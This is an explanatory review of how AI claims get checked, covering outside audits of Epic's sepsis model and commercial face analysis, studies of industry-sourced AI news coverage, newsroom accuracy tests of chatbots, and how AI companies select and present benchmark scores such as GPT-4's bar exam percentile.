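Epic objected that the researchers had chosen a low threshold. According to Jercich, in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company said a low threshold would suit a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, while ward doctors and nurses would need a higher one. But the Michigan hospital used that threshold, which was within Epic's recommended range. A higher threshold would also have missed more cases, and it would not have changed the AUC, which measures how well the scores rank patients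 across all thresholds.

Epic had a better point about patients whom doctors overlook. The model flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, and Epic correctly described them as people whom staff might otherwise have missed. The researchers reported that these patients made up 7% of all sepsis cases, and staff would have had to respond to 38 alerts for each one.

The best evidence in Epic's favour came later in 2021, from a randomised trial at MetroHealth, a Cleveland hospital system. ContagionLive's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics* reports that the final analysis covered 598 emergency patients. Staff saw the model's warnings for 285 of them, and the hospital silenced the warnings for the other 313. Epic's director of nursing informatics said in Siwicki's *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research on its sepsis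 early warning* that patients in the first group received antibiotics almost an hour sooner. MetroHealth also reported that these patients had more days alive and out of hospital.

The trial does not contradict the Michigan figures. It tested the warnings together with a team of doctors and pharmacists who had a plan for responding to them. Even a mediocre alert may help if it makes someone act sooner. The model may also have worked better in Cleveland. A study of nine hospitals, described in the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, found that the model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once.

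*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the model could identify sepsis that doctors did not already suspect, using 77,582 stays at the Michigan hospital. The AUC was 0.87 with every score up to discharge, but 0.62 with only the scores from before a patient met the criteria for sepsis. Removing scores from after a doctor had ordered a relevant test or treatment lowered it further to 0.47, slightly worse than a coin toss. Much of the model's apparent skill came from data that doctors had generated because they already suspected sepsis. Epic responded in Becker's Hospital Review's *Accuracy of Epic's sepsis model faces scrutiny* that hospitals using the same model had published better results for patients, including 44% lower odds of dying from sepsis.

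### The revised sepsis model

By then Epic had a new version. According to *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2022), the company started work on it in February 2021, before the first Michigan study appeared, and released it in 2022. The new model uses Sepsis-3, an international clinical definition, and hospitals can train it on their own records.

Outside tests have largely confirmed Epic's accuracy figures for this version. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, examined 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems. They measured an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported. The AUC was still 0.80 to 0.90 when they counted only scores from before doctors showed signs of suspecting sepsis.

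False alarms were still common. With the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, between 13% and 26% of alerts were correct, compared with 7% to 14% for the old model in the same hospitals. The researchers also left out patients who developed sepsis within an hour of arriving and before a blood count was available, because the model cannot score them reliably. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan.

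The model's measured performance still depends on how sepsis is defined. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran the new model silently on 198,494 visits to the Mass General Brigham hospitals in Massachusetts. The AUC ranged from 0.85 to 0.94 across three standard definitions. At one threshold, the model caught 82% of Sepsis-3 cases, and 11% of its alerts were correct.

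These AUCs are calculated from one score per patient, the highest up to the onset of sepsis or the end of the stay, but a nurse sees only the current score. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.86 when each patient counts once and 0.62 when every score counts separately.

In August 2025, Epic said that 95 health care organisations were using the new model, while more than 100 still used the original.

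### Gender Shades

In 2017, anyone with an account could send a photograph to Microsoft, IBM or the Chinese service Face++ and receive a guess at whether it showed a man or a woman. Joy Buolamwini of the MIT Media Lab and Timnit Gebru of Microsoft Research tested all three services. Because Gebru worked for Microsoft, the audit was not wholly independent of the industry, but others could repeat it without the company's permission.

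In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) first looked at the photographs that researchers were using to test facial analysis software. People with lighter skin made up 79.6% of one well-known collection, IJB-A, and 86.2% of another, Adience. They built a more balanced collection from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Finland, Iceland and Sweden. They sorted the faces by gender and by skin type, using a six-point scale from dermatology, and counted each system's mistakes for each group.

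Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test on newer versions in *Actionable Auditing*. The table gives error rates from both audits.

| System | Everyone, 2017 | Lighter-skinned men, 2017 | Darker-skinned women, 2017 | Darker-skinned women, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 0.0% | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 0.8% | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 0.3% | 34.7% | 17.0% |

Microsoft could have described its 2017 system as about 94% accurate without saying anything false, yet it misclassified one in five darker-skinned women. A less balanced collection would have made it look better still. Suppose 86.2% of the people in a test have lighter skin, as in Adience, and half of each skin group are women. Microsoft's error rates for the other two groups were 6.0% for darker-skinned men and 1.7% for lighter-skinned women. Its overall error rate would then be

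0.069 × 20.8% + 0.069 × 6.0% + 0.431 × 1.7% + 0.431 × 0.0% ≈ 2.6%

The software would make the same mistakes on the same kinds of face, but its overall error rate would be less than half as high.

All three companies released new versions within about a year, and each new version had a lower error rate for darker-skinned women. Raji and Buolamwini also tested Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had left out. Amazon's product misclassified 31.4% of darker-skinned women, and Kairos's misclassified 22.5%. This suggests that publicity helped push the first three companies to improve, though the comparison covers only five companies and cannot rule out other reasons. Those three also knew which photographs the first audit had used, so some of the gain may not carry over to other faces.

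### NIST's face recognition tests

Guessing someone's gender is a different task from face recognition, in which software decides whether two photographs show the same person. Police forces and border agencies that buy face recognition software have had independent test results for much longer. NIST, which also scored the speech recognition contests, has tested commercial face recognition since 2000. Since 2017 it has tested continuously, so a company can submit a new version without waiting for the next round.

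Developers send their software to NIST, which runs it on photographs they have never seen and names each developer in the published results. NIST reports both false positives, where the software matches photographs of two different people, and false negatives, where it fails to match two photographs of the same person. A buyer can compare many suppliers on the same photographs and choose according to which error would do more harm. A false positive could let a stranger unlock a phone or lead police to the wrong suspect.

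These tests have shown progress as well as faults. NIST reported in 2018 that the best software failed to find the right person in about 0.2% of database searches, down from 4% in 2014. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test Part 3: Demographic Effects* (2019) covered 189 algorithms from 99 developers, using 18 million photographs of more than 8 million people. When comparing pairs of photographs, many algorithms produced 10 to 100 times as many false positives for Asian and African American faces as for white ones. Some of the most accurate algorithms showed little or no difference when searching a database. Because the differences varied widely between developers, a buyer who knew only that face recognition was biased could not have known which products to avoid.

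Taking part is voluntary, however, and Amazon did not submit its software for the 2019 study. The version a company submits may also differ from the one it sells. Companies can still advertise accuracy figures that nobody else has checked, and regulators have since brought cases over false ones.

### What outside testers needed

Two researchers could audit three face analysis products because anyone could buy access to them. They had no suitable test set, so they made one from politicians' public portraits. Microsoft had offered its face service since 2015, about three years before the researchers published.

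Epic's model runs inside hospitals' own record systems, so the Michigan researchers could test it only because their hospital was a customer. They also needed the records of tens of thousands of patients. Their study came out three years after the model's release, and the first large test of the new version across several health systems again took more than three years.

To test whether Watson for Oncology helped patients, researchers would have needed to find hospitals willing to treat some patients with its advice and others without it, and then follow both groups. Yoon Sup Choi, a South Korean investor who wrote a book on AI in medicine, told STAT that regulators in South Korea and America did not require such a trial. He said IBM had little to gain from one because hospitals were already using the product, while a poor result would be bad news for the whole company. By then, IBM had been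 selling the system for three years without completing a study of its effect on patients.

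## Where news reports about AI get their claims, 2018 to 2026

For *An Industry-Led Debate*, the Oxford researchers Brennen, Howard and Nielsen (2018) studied eight months of AI coverage in six mainstream British outlets. Nearly 60% of the articles were about new industry products, announcements or initiatives, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry and industry sources* (2018). A third of the sources came from industry, and most of those were chief executives or other senior managers. About 17% of the sources were academics, and industry sources outnumbered government ones six to one.

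These figures suggest that companies largely decided which AI topics British journalists covered. They are weaker evidence of what readers learned about the technology's abilities, because the products included running shoes and sex robots, and a story prompted by a launch can still question the product. However, the researchers thought this seldom happened. Journalists often presented AI as a good solution to problems such as cancer and rarely asked whether it was the best one.

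### Academics with jobs in industry

Reporters can check a company's claims about AI with academics, but those academics may also work for companies. In 2019, the Reuters Institute's *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?* counted how often 114 major news outlets had mentioned, since 1980, each of the 150 most cited academic AI specialists in Britain and the 150 most cited in the United States. The 16% with industry ties received 64.8% of the mentions but only 18.3% of the academic citations, so scientific influence does not explain their share of news coverage.

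That is roughly nine times as many mentions per person as colleagues without such ties. The researchers also built a statistical model that accounted for citations, gender, field and length of career. Its estimates of the ratio were about 35 in Britain and 21 in America, but they were so uncertain that the simple average is probably the safer figure.

The link could run in either direction. Large technology companies have press offices that promote their researchers' work, but they also hire academics who are already well known. One British journalist complained that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had "bought up everybody". An industry job does not make a scientist wrong. However, the 2018 count may understate the industry's presence, because some of the academics in it may also have had industry ties. If they had such ties in the same proportion as the academics in the later British data,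 about 43% of all sources would have had some link to industry, rather than 33%. This estimate is rough because the second study looked only at the most cited scholars.

### Canada, Brazil and beyond

Canadian reporters also returned to a few familiar experts. In *News coverage of artificial intelligence reflects business and government hype*, Dandurand, McKelvey and Roberge (2023) analysed newspaper articles from 2012 to 2021 and interviewed journalists who had covered AI in those years. They found nearly 500 mentions of Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the field who founded an AI institute in Montreal, in 344 articles. The most cited critic was the physicist Stephen Hawking, with 71 mentions. One journalist asked the researchers who could be better to talk about AI than the person making it.

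Dandurand and colleagues count Bengio among AI's advocates because he built his career on the technology and encouraged its adoption. The label fits him less well after March 2023, when he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development. The researchers reply that such warnings also shape what the public expects of AI, and that scientists who make predictions in the press rarely have to answer for them.

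*Artificial Intelligence in Brazilian News* (Hernandes and Corsi, 2024) examined 3,560 articles that 13 popular online outlets published between July 2023 and February 2024, using software to sort them by the words they contained. The economy accounted for 44% of the articles, society for 26%, products for 23% and culture for 6%. Fifteen of the 20 names that appeared most often were related to large technology companies, and the top three were ChatGPT, OpenAI and Google. The outlets published an average of about 15 articles about AI a day. On the busiest day they published 53, and 19 of them covered the launch of Google's Bard chatbot in Brazil.

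Some of the Brazilian evidence is less clear than the study's summary, which describes the space for social concerns as limited. A second sorting program, run as a check, made society the largest category, with 944 articles to the economy's 556, but could not confidently place about 1,000 others. Two of the four busiest days came when Brazil's electoral court set rules for the use of AI in campaigns, which was not a corporate event. The software also counted how often company names appeared, and newspapers also name companies when criticising them.

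African coverage shows a similar pattern. *AI Hype Through an African Lens* (Nkoala, Matsilele and colleagues, 2025) examines online news from the continent. According to the Daily Maverick's account of the research (2025), Google, Microsoft and ChatGPT were among the most frequent terms, while "Africa" and "African" were scarce.

Saba Rebecca Brause and colleagues provide the broadest summary, a review of 30 published studies of AI coverage. Nielsen, in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, reports that most of those studies found positive evaluations of the technology and a focus on economics. He also warns that studies of this kind mostly predate the surge of reporting on generative AI. The British, Canadian and American counts all end before OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, and the Brazilian one ends in February 2024, so they cover a period when AI was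 a minor subject for journalists or had just become a major one.

### Evidence of a more cautious press

*Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) found little hype about AI in leading newspapers. Trained coders read 208 articles about AI published in the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal between July 2021 and June 2022, so this study also covers a period before ChatGPT.

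Benefits predominated in 46% of the articles and drawbacks in 37%. More than half mentioned technical shortcomings. Most used the language of neither hype nor disappointment, and disappointment was more common than hype. Grand claims were usually confined to a sentence or two connected with someone from industry who had a stake in the product. The newspapers differed widely, with the Wall Street Journal emphasising benefits in 58% of its articles and the Washington Post in only 29%.

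An article's tone depended heavily on whom the reporter quoted. Vicsek and colleagues recorded whether each article cited people with a stake in the AI product it discussed, including university researchers who had helped develop it.

| People cited in the article | Articles | Mainly benefits | Mainly costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only people with a stake in the product | 52 | 71% | 21% |
| People with a stake, and others | 115 | 46% | 32% |
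| Nobody with a stake | 41 | 12% | 71% |

Adding an outside voice may partly explain why an article is more critical, but the subject can also determine both the sources and the tone. A reporter who sets out to write about a faulty product will look for critics, while one asked for a short item on a launch may not. Some articles were also critical without an outside voice. In the New York Times, 38% of the articles that quoted only interested parties still emphasised costs, usually because the journalist supplied the criticism. In the Wall Street Journal the figure was 7%.

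João Magalhães of the University of Manchester and Rik Smit of the University of Groningen also dispute the idea that journalists have simply hyped AI. For *Less hype, more drama*, they examined coverage in the New York Times, De Volkskrant in the Netherlands and Folha de S.Paulo in Brazil from June 2020 to September 2023, a period that includes ChatGPT's first ten months. They found that reporters in all three countries wrote about struggles between companies, governments, experts and citizens, and often compared AI to nuclear weapons. The reporters presented AI's effects as unavoidable but the direction of those effects as uncertain.

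Magalhães still faults the journalists. He argues that presenting AI as inevitable served the interests of the large technology companies, and that journalists could have given more space to people who wanted to resist it. This is a judgement about what newspapers ought to print, and an editor could reasonably answer that the companies did have the power to spread the technology. But his argument also shows why a gloomy article about AI isn't necessarily independent.

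### How a critical story can rest on a company's claim

Suppose a developer announces that its new model can do 70% of a paralegal's work. A reporter writes a worried article, interviews a paralegal, a union official and a professor of ethics, and gives the company a single paragraph. The 70% figure still comes from the company, and none of the people interviewed has tested the model, so their worry is only as well founded as that figure. A researcher classifying the article would nonetheless record a negative tone and mostly outside sources.

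The American data are consistent with this. People with a stake in the product appeared in 167 of the 208 articles, or 80%, even though the overall tone was cautious. Most of those articles also quoted someone else, as good reporting requires, but an outside source can put a claim in context without being able to check it.

Journalists disagree about how much to trust what executives tell them. Jasmine Sun, who writes about AI for The Atlantic, said in The Objective's *Should journalism have an industry-wide ethics policy for covering artificial intelligence?* (2026) that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, believes his own predictions of huge losses of office jobs, though he may be wrong. The writer Ed Zitron answered that AI companies are "actively incentivized to mislead you". Bode (2026), in *"CEO Said A Thing!" Journalism*, complains about reporters who repeat an executive's claims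 without context or challenge. Sun is probably right that many executives are sincere, but their honest mistakes can mislead readers about what a product can do as much as marketing does.

To measure directly how much AI news relies on companies' claims, researchers would have to record whether anyone outside the company had checked each reported claim about what an AI system can do. Counts of subjects, sources and tone provide indirect evidence that companies supply much of the material for AI news, but they can't show how many of the claims were false.

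### Why announcements become news

Editors want a reason to run a story today. As Marisa Porto, who teaches journalism at the University of North Carolina, said in Straight Arrow's *AI is evolving faster than the news can tell you what's happening*, "The system rewards what's new to the marketplace." A company that launches a model gives editors that reason, along with test scores, quotations and someone to interview. Outside testers can offer a story only after they finish testing, when the product may no longer be new.

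Press offices also make it easier to write stories quickly. A British technology journalist told the Reuters Institute's researchers that at least one email a day mentioned AI. Some reporters denied writing stories from press releases, but others did it regularly. Some also took quotations from releases or from other outlets' articles, so a scientist who had been quoted once was likely to be quoted again. This helps explain why the ten most mentioned scholars in each country received at least 70% of all mentions, while more than half of the scholars received none.

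Few newsrooms had specialists who could do much more. Cade Metz told The Objective that when ChatGPT arrived he was "essentially the only reporter covering this stuff" at the New York Times, one of the world's best-staffed newspapers. Scott Brennen, who led the 2018 study, pointed to cuts in science and technology reporting. Hernandes and Corsi describe the same problem in Brazil, where financial trouble has left general reporters to cover technical subjects. A general reporter with an afternoon to write a story can call an expert but can't test a model on hundreds of questions.

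Companies can also choose which journalists to give access to. Steven Levy, who has written about technology for more than four decades, told the Columbia Journalism Review in 2025 that AI companies "want their stories told". Anthropic had let him sit in on meetings and interview Amodei several times, and he thought his reputation for fair stories had helped. Levy also interviews critics, and he argues that detailed accounts from inside a company are useful to those critics. But companies can withdraw access. After Levy published a book about Facebook, the company told him that he had done a fair job and that nobody would get such access again.

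Executives now need reporters less. Kyle Paoletta's *Autonomous Agents* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2026) describes a group of popular podcasts by and for people in the AI business. OpenAI bought one of them, *TBPN*, in the spring of 2026 for more than $100 million. Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm that has put billions of dollars into AI companies, produces another. Four venture capitalists host a third, *All-In*. When the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and warned that AI could kill everyone, the hosts discussed whether the warning was part of a campaign for regulation. One of them, David Sacks, reasonably asked what evidence Coxon had that the public did not. Reporters could ask companies the same question more often.

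AI companies also pay news organisations directly. In an August 2026 interview with the Columbia Journalism Review, Axios chief executive Jim VandeHei defended its deal with OpenAI, saying that a publisher should accept a fair price for its content. The industry's critics fund journalism too. Semafor reported in *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* that the Tarbell Center, a nonprofit, has placed early-career reporters at Time, Bloomberg and The Verge. Tarbell says it supports independent journalism that holds AI companies to account. These payments don't show that anyone changed a story, but readers have reason to want to know about them.

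The most serious gap may come after the first day of coverage. Porto said that reporting lacks follow-up on whether the product worked, whether people adopted it, and whether it solved its intended problem. These questions take months to answer, and by then reporters have usually moved on to another launch.

### What newsrooms can test for themselves

Some remedies require few resources. Dandurand and colleagues advise reporters to separate what AI has done from what someone expects it to do. The Reuters Institute's researchers suggest contacting some of the leading scholars the press has ignored. Cutts (2026), in *AI is Changing Science*, tells science reporters that knowing their own field well helps them see through exaggeration. Journalists on a March 2026 panel recommended working with academic researchers and revisiting companies' public claims, according to *What the 2026 AI and Future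 of News conference revealed*.

Reporters can also try the products. Levy, who doesn't think AI is overhyped, says nobody needs a press officer to see that language models are remarkable, because anyone can use one. A reporter who tries a chatbot can see that it writes a competent letter, but learning how often it gets facts wrong takes many questions and someone qualified to mark the answers.

The Columbia Journalism Review's *Journalists Need Their Own Benchmark Tests for AI Tools* (2025) proposes that news organisations build their own tests. Researchers at Northwestern University brought together 23 journalists to plan one. They settled on six uses, including summarising documents, background research and checking facts. They found it hard to write a general test because newsrooms work so differently and sharing real material could expose confidential information. The article suggests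 that each newsroom also design "fail tests" for the tasks it cares about most.

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it emphasised the model's better reasoning about images. Researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism found a slight improvement when they asked GPT-5 when, where and by whom a photograph was taken. Bellingcat, a group that investigates using public sources, found it significantly worse than an older OpenAI model at working out where a picture was taken. OpenAI's general claim could be true even if an investigator who upgraded got worse results on a particular task.

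Individual journalists have run tests too. Hilke Schellmann tried several AI tools on reporting tasks in 2025. She found some good enough for summarising meetings, but in the Columbia Journalism Review she called the results for research "a disaster".

The BBC asked ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and Perplexity 100 questions about the news and told them to use BBC articles where possible. BBC journalists who knew the subjects then marked the answers on criteria including accuracy, sourcing, impartiality and context. In February 2025 the BBC reported that 51% of the answers had a significant problem. Of the answers that cited BBC material, 19% introduced factual errors. The assistants had also altered or invented 13% of the quotations they attributed to BBC articles.

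The European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, then organised a larger test with the BBC. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, marked about 3,000 answers from the same four assistants. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, serious sourcing faults in 31% and major inaccuracies in 20%. In the BBC's own results, the assistants had improved since the first test, but errors were still common.

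Gemini raised the overall figure of 45%, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, largely because of poor sourcing. If each assistant answered about the same number of questions, the other three averaged about 35%. A missing or misleading source can count as a significant problem even when the answer is correct, so the 20% is a better guide than the 45% to how often the assistants got important facts wrong.

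The broadcasters were well placed to judge the answers because they knew what their own articles had said, but they also had a stake in the results. AI assistants compete with them for readers, and publishers are in dispute with AI companies over the use of their work. Like Buolamwini and Gebru, the broadcasters did not need the companies' permission, but the test took time to organise. The journalists collected the answers in May and June 2025 and published the results in October. By then, OpenAI had replaced the main model behind ChatGPT.

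## How companies choose and report test scores, 2023 to 2026

When OpenAI launched its GPT-4 language model on 14 March 2023, it said the model had passed a simulated bar exam, the licensing test for American lawyers, with a score around the top 10% of test takers. News outlets and legal scholars repeated the figure. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) looked like a scientific paper but had not been peer reviewed.

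OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 gave the model's scores on some 30 exams and seven standard benchmarks. Some scores were poor, such as a ranking below the 5th percentile in competitive programming and between the 8th and 22nd percentiles on a high-school English literature exam. OpenAI did not disclose the model's size, its training data, how it was trained or how much computing power that took. The company cited competition and safety, and said it would share more with outside parties who could advise it on what to publish. Outsiders with access to GPT-4 could ask it questions, but they could not look up whether those questions were in its training data.

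Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) write in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* that press releases and company blog posts have largely replaced peer-reviewed papers as the way people learn what a new model can do. Speed is one good reason for the change. Leading AI conferences usually publish papers five or six months after the submission deadline, and by then the company may be selling a newer model. But a peer reviewer can ask for a missing comparison before publication, and nobody outside the company has that power over a blog post.

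### Which rival and which benchmarks

In March 2024 Anthropic launched Claude 3 Opus and compared it with GPT-4. Lawrence Chan, a researcher who works on AI evaluations, examined the comparison that July in *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?*

| Benchmark | Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (questions in 57 academic subjects) | 86.8% | 86.4% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 50.45% | 35.7% |
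| HumanEval (programming) | 84.9% | 67.0% |
| MATH (mathematics) | 60.1% | 52.9% |

The GPT-4 scores came from the model's launch a year earlier. OpenAI had since released a better version, GPT-4 Turbo, which beat Claude on more than half of the benchmarks where both had results. Anthropic did mention in a footnote that Microsoft researchers had reported higher scores for GPT-4. Chan read the Microsoft team's code and found that they had tested GPT-4 Turbo.

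Chan still thought, from using the models, that Claude 3 was slightly better than any GPT-4 model available at the time. He also accepted that choosing a rival model for a fair comparison is hard. Companies update their models without publishing new scores, and they withdraw old versions that a competitor might want to test.

When OpenAI launched GPT-4o that May, its announcement included only six of the ten standard benchmarks that Anthropic had used for Claude 3. Chan wondered whether GPT-4o had done worse than Claude on the other four, though he had no scores to show it. To see how much such a choice can matter, suppose two equally good models each have an even chance of leading on any of ten unrelated benchmarks. The chance that one particular model leads on six benchmarks named in advance is 1 in 64, or less than 2%. But if its maker can see all ten results before choosing which six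 to publish, it can report a lead on all six whenever the model leads on at least six of the ten, which happens 38% of the time.

A single average can also hide the result a buyer needs. Google's PaLM model scored 69.6% on MMLU, against 65% for a version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5, but the OpenAI model was substantially better at coding and mathematics. A programmer who chose between them by MMLU score would have picked the wrong model.

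### How the company asks the questions

OpenAI reported that GPT-4o scored 88.7% on MMLU, 1.9 points above Claude 3 Opus. OpenAI had used chain-of-thought prompting, which tells a model to work through a problem in steps before it answers, while the rivals' scores came from tests without it. When GPT-4o was tested with the same method as its rivals, it scored 87.2%, which cut its lead to 0.4 points.

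MMLU has about 16,000 questions, so if we treat the two scores as unrelated, the formula in Section 1 gives a margin of error of about 0.7 points for the difference between them. A lead of 0.4 points could be chance. A lead of 1.9 points is too large to be chance, but most of it came from the prompt. OpenAI's caption said that GPT-4o had used chain-of-thought prompting, but Chan complains that it obscured the fact that the other models had not.

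The GPT-4 report contains a similar comparison on GSM-8K, a set of primary-school mathematics problems. GPT-4 scored 92.0% and its predecessor, GPT-3.5, scored 57.1%, but OpenAI listed chain-of-thought prompting only for GPT-4. OpenAI had also included some of the benchmark's practice problems in GPT-4's training data. It disclosed both facts and advised readers to treat the score as between a test on unfamiliar material and the result of special preparation. Readers still can't tell how much of the 35-point gain came from a better model.

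### Nine out of ten test takers

The Uniform Bar Exam is marked out of 400, with half the points from 200 multiple-choice questions and half from essays. OpenAI's collaborators at Casetext, a legal AI company, and at a Stanford centre ran the exam, and OpenAI reported a score of 298. OpenAI called the percentiles in its report conservative but gave no source for the bar exam percentile.

The likely source is a footnote in a draft paper by the people who ran the test. They had compared GPT-4 with people who took the Illinois bar exam in February. Most February candidates failed the exam in July, and they tend to score much lower than July candidates. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, calculated how the same score would rank among other groups of candidates.

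| GPT-4 compared with | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates in Illinois | about 90th percentile | 95th | 69th |
| July candidates in Illinois | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| People taking the exam for the first time | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| First-time candidates who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The last two rows are estimates, because the exam's organisers do not publish percentiles. Martínez assumed that scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. First-time candidates average about 287.6 points, and his results imply a standard deviation of about 35. GPT-4's distance above the average, measured in standard deviations, is then

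z = (298 − 287.6) / 35 ≈ 0.30

In a normal distribution, about 62% of people score below that point. The most common pass mark is 270, and about 31% of first-time candidates fall below it. Among those who passed, the share who scored below GPT-4 is therefore

(0.62 − 0.31) / (1 − 0.31) ≈ 0.45

Martínez's abstract gives this last figure as the 48th percentile, but his own table and this calculation both give the 45th.

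Two of the original testers, the law professors Daniel Martin Katz and Michael Bommarito, stood by the 90th percentile in Reuters' *Stellar or so-so?* (2023). They called it conservative because they had excluded GPT-4's high essay scores and compared the model with candidates from before the pandemic, which may have harmed students' learning. Neither reason addresses the repeat candidates. Their claim that GPT-4 passed is stronger. They put its score at 297, well above Arizona's high pass mark of 273, according to the ABA Journal's *Latest version of ChatGPT aces bar exam with score nearing 90th percentile*.

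Martínez also checked the score by running the multiple-choice section 50 times. He measured 75.6% accuracy, close to the original testers' 75.7%. The prompt again made a large difference. GPT-4 scored 70.9% with a bare instruction to answer the question and 79.5% with sample questions and worked answers. Among first-time candidates, those scores fall at the 64th and 87th percentiles on this half of the exam.

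He had less confidence in the essay marks. Some of the original testers, who were lawyers but not trained bar examiners, compared GPT-4's essays with good answers from Maryland. The team did not report using the official marking guide, and at first the markers knew which essays were GPT-4's. Strict examiners might have given a higher or lower score.

GPT-4 was still a substantial improvement on GPT-3.5, which had scored at about the 2nd percentile among first-time candidates. But "better than nine out of ten test takers" suggests a comparison with people who are about to become lawyers, and GPT-4 was roughly average in that group, with weak essays.

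### Checking for leaked questions

OpenAI also checked whether GPT-4's training data contained the test questions. It removed spaces and symbols from each question, took three random strings of 50 characters, and searched the training data for them. If any string appeared, OpenAI counted the question as contaminated. It then calculated a second score without the contaminated questions and, for the exams, reported the lower of the two.

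OpenAI's "GPT-4 Technical Report" found that 25% of the programming problems in HumanEval matched text in the model's training data. Excluding those problems lowered GPT-4's score only from 67.0% to 65.6%. On the law school admission test, 39% of the questions matched, but GPT-4 scored higher when they were excluded. Because the differences were mostly small and went in both directions, OpenAI concluded that contamination had little effect.

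OpenAI acknowledged that the method can miss reworded questions because it only finds exact copies. The company also did not check the smaller set of data from the last stage of training. Mitchell (2023), in *How do we know how smart AI systems are?*, cites critics who found that GPT-4 did much better on one set of coding problems published before 2021, when its training data ended, than on later ones. She considers this strong evidence that the model had seen the earlier problems. The later problems might also have been harder, and outsiders could not check which explanation was right without the training data.

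### Correct numbers in footnotes

Chan answers the question in his title with "Of course not", but he writes that outright fraud is rare and that specific claims about benchmark scores "are almost always correct". He could criticise the comparison for GPT-4o because OpenAI had described the prompting in a caption. OpenAI also volunteered the facts about GSM-8K, and it excluded the BIG-bench benchmark after discovering that it had accidentally trained GPT-4 on part of it.

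This is a valid defence of the companies, and the small print helps anyone with time to read it. But it didn't explain the bar exam percentile. And as Section 4 described, many reporters have only an afternoon to write about a launch, so they are more likely to repeat "88.7%" than the caption beneath it.

Chan advises readers to trust large gaps more than small ones, check exactly what a company compared, and try models on their own tasks. A gap of 15 points on GPQA probably reflects a real difference, even if the rival's score is out of date.

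### A year of launch announcements

Baack and colleagues collected every benchmark mentioned in the announcements of 139 models that 11 major developers released in 2025. The developers included OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and four Chinese companies. Of the 139 announcements, 112 mentioned at least one benchmark, and together they mentioned 231 different ones.

Of these benchmarks, 63.2% were each used by only one developer, and 38.5% each appeared in the announcement of only one model. The most common, a mathematics test called AIME 2025, appeared in 46.8% of the announcements, while the fifteenth most common appeared in only 16%.

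These figures make comparison look harder than it usually is. They give an obscure benchmark that one company mentioned once the same weight as a famous one. The sample also includes models that produce images, sound or video, which need different tests from a chatbot. 74.5% of the announcements mentioned at least one of five popular benchmarks of general knowledge and reasoning, so a buyer could often find some scores to compare.

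Even when companies used the same test, they described it differently. The LiveCodeBench paper describes its test as a measure of programming ability, but only 53.7% of the announcements that used the test presented it that way. Others put it under headings such as "reasoning", and xAI, the maker of the Grok models, moved it from "coding" to "cost-efficient intelligence".

Companies also write many of the tests. Of the people who wrote the benchmarks, 43.9% worked in industry and 39.0% in academia, and the industry share was 49.3% for benchmarks published in 2025. Developers had wholly or partly created 36 of the benchmarks on which they scored their own models, and OpenAI alone had created ten. A company may have good reasons to write a test, for example when no existing one covers a new ability, but it then chooses both the questions and which results to publish.

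Known errors in a benchmark did little to discourage companies from using it. Humanity's Last Exam is a collection of very hard academic questions. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse reported that published research contradicted the official answers to about 29% of the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions. More than 60% of the benchmark's mentions in 2025 came after that report.

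Baack and colleagues conclude that companies use highlighted benchmarks less as standard measurements than as "flexible narrative devices" for telling a story of progress. The evidence on selection and labelling supports this, but the researchers did not ask the companies why they chose each test. They covered only one year, so they cannot show directly that announcements used to be better. One of them categorised the benchmarks, though all three discussed the results. They found that no benchmark in the announcements dealt with bias or safety, but they left out system cards, where companies usually report those tests. Fewer people read system cards than announcements.

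### From a narrow test to a broad ability

Even if a company has chosen a fair rival, used the same prompts and found no leaked questions, a reader may draw too broad a conclusion from the score. *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI* (Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an AI system that was better overall than six radiologists at finding breast cancer on scans, but missed several cancers that all six had found. A hospital that saw only the average might replace its radiologists with the system, even though the individual results give it a reason to use both.

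"Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI," a 2023 paper in *Science*, recommends that developers publish a system's answer and score for every test question. This would let outsiders look for patterns of failure without paying to repeat the whole test. Almost nobody did so at the time, and one analysis the paper cites found that only 4% of papers at leading AI conferences and journals reported their results in full.

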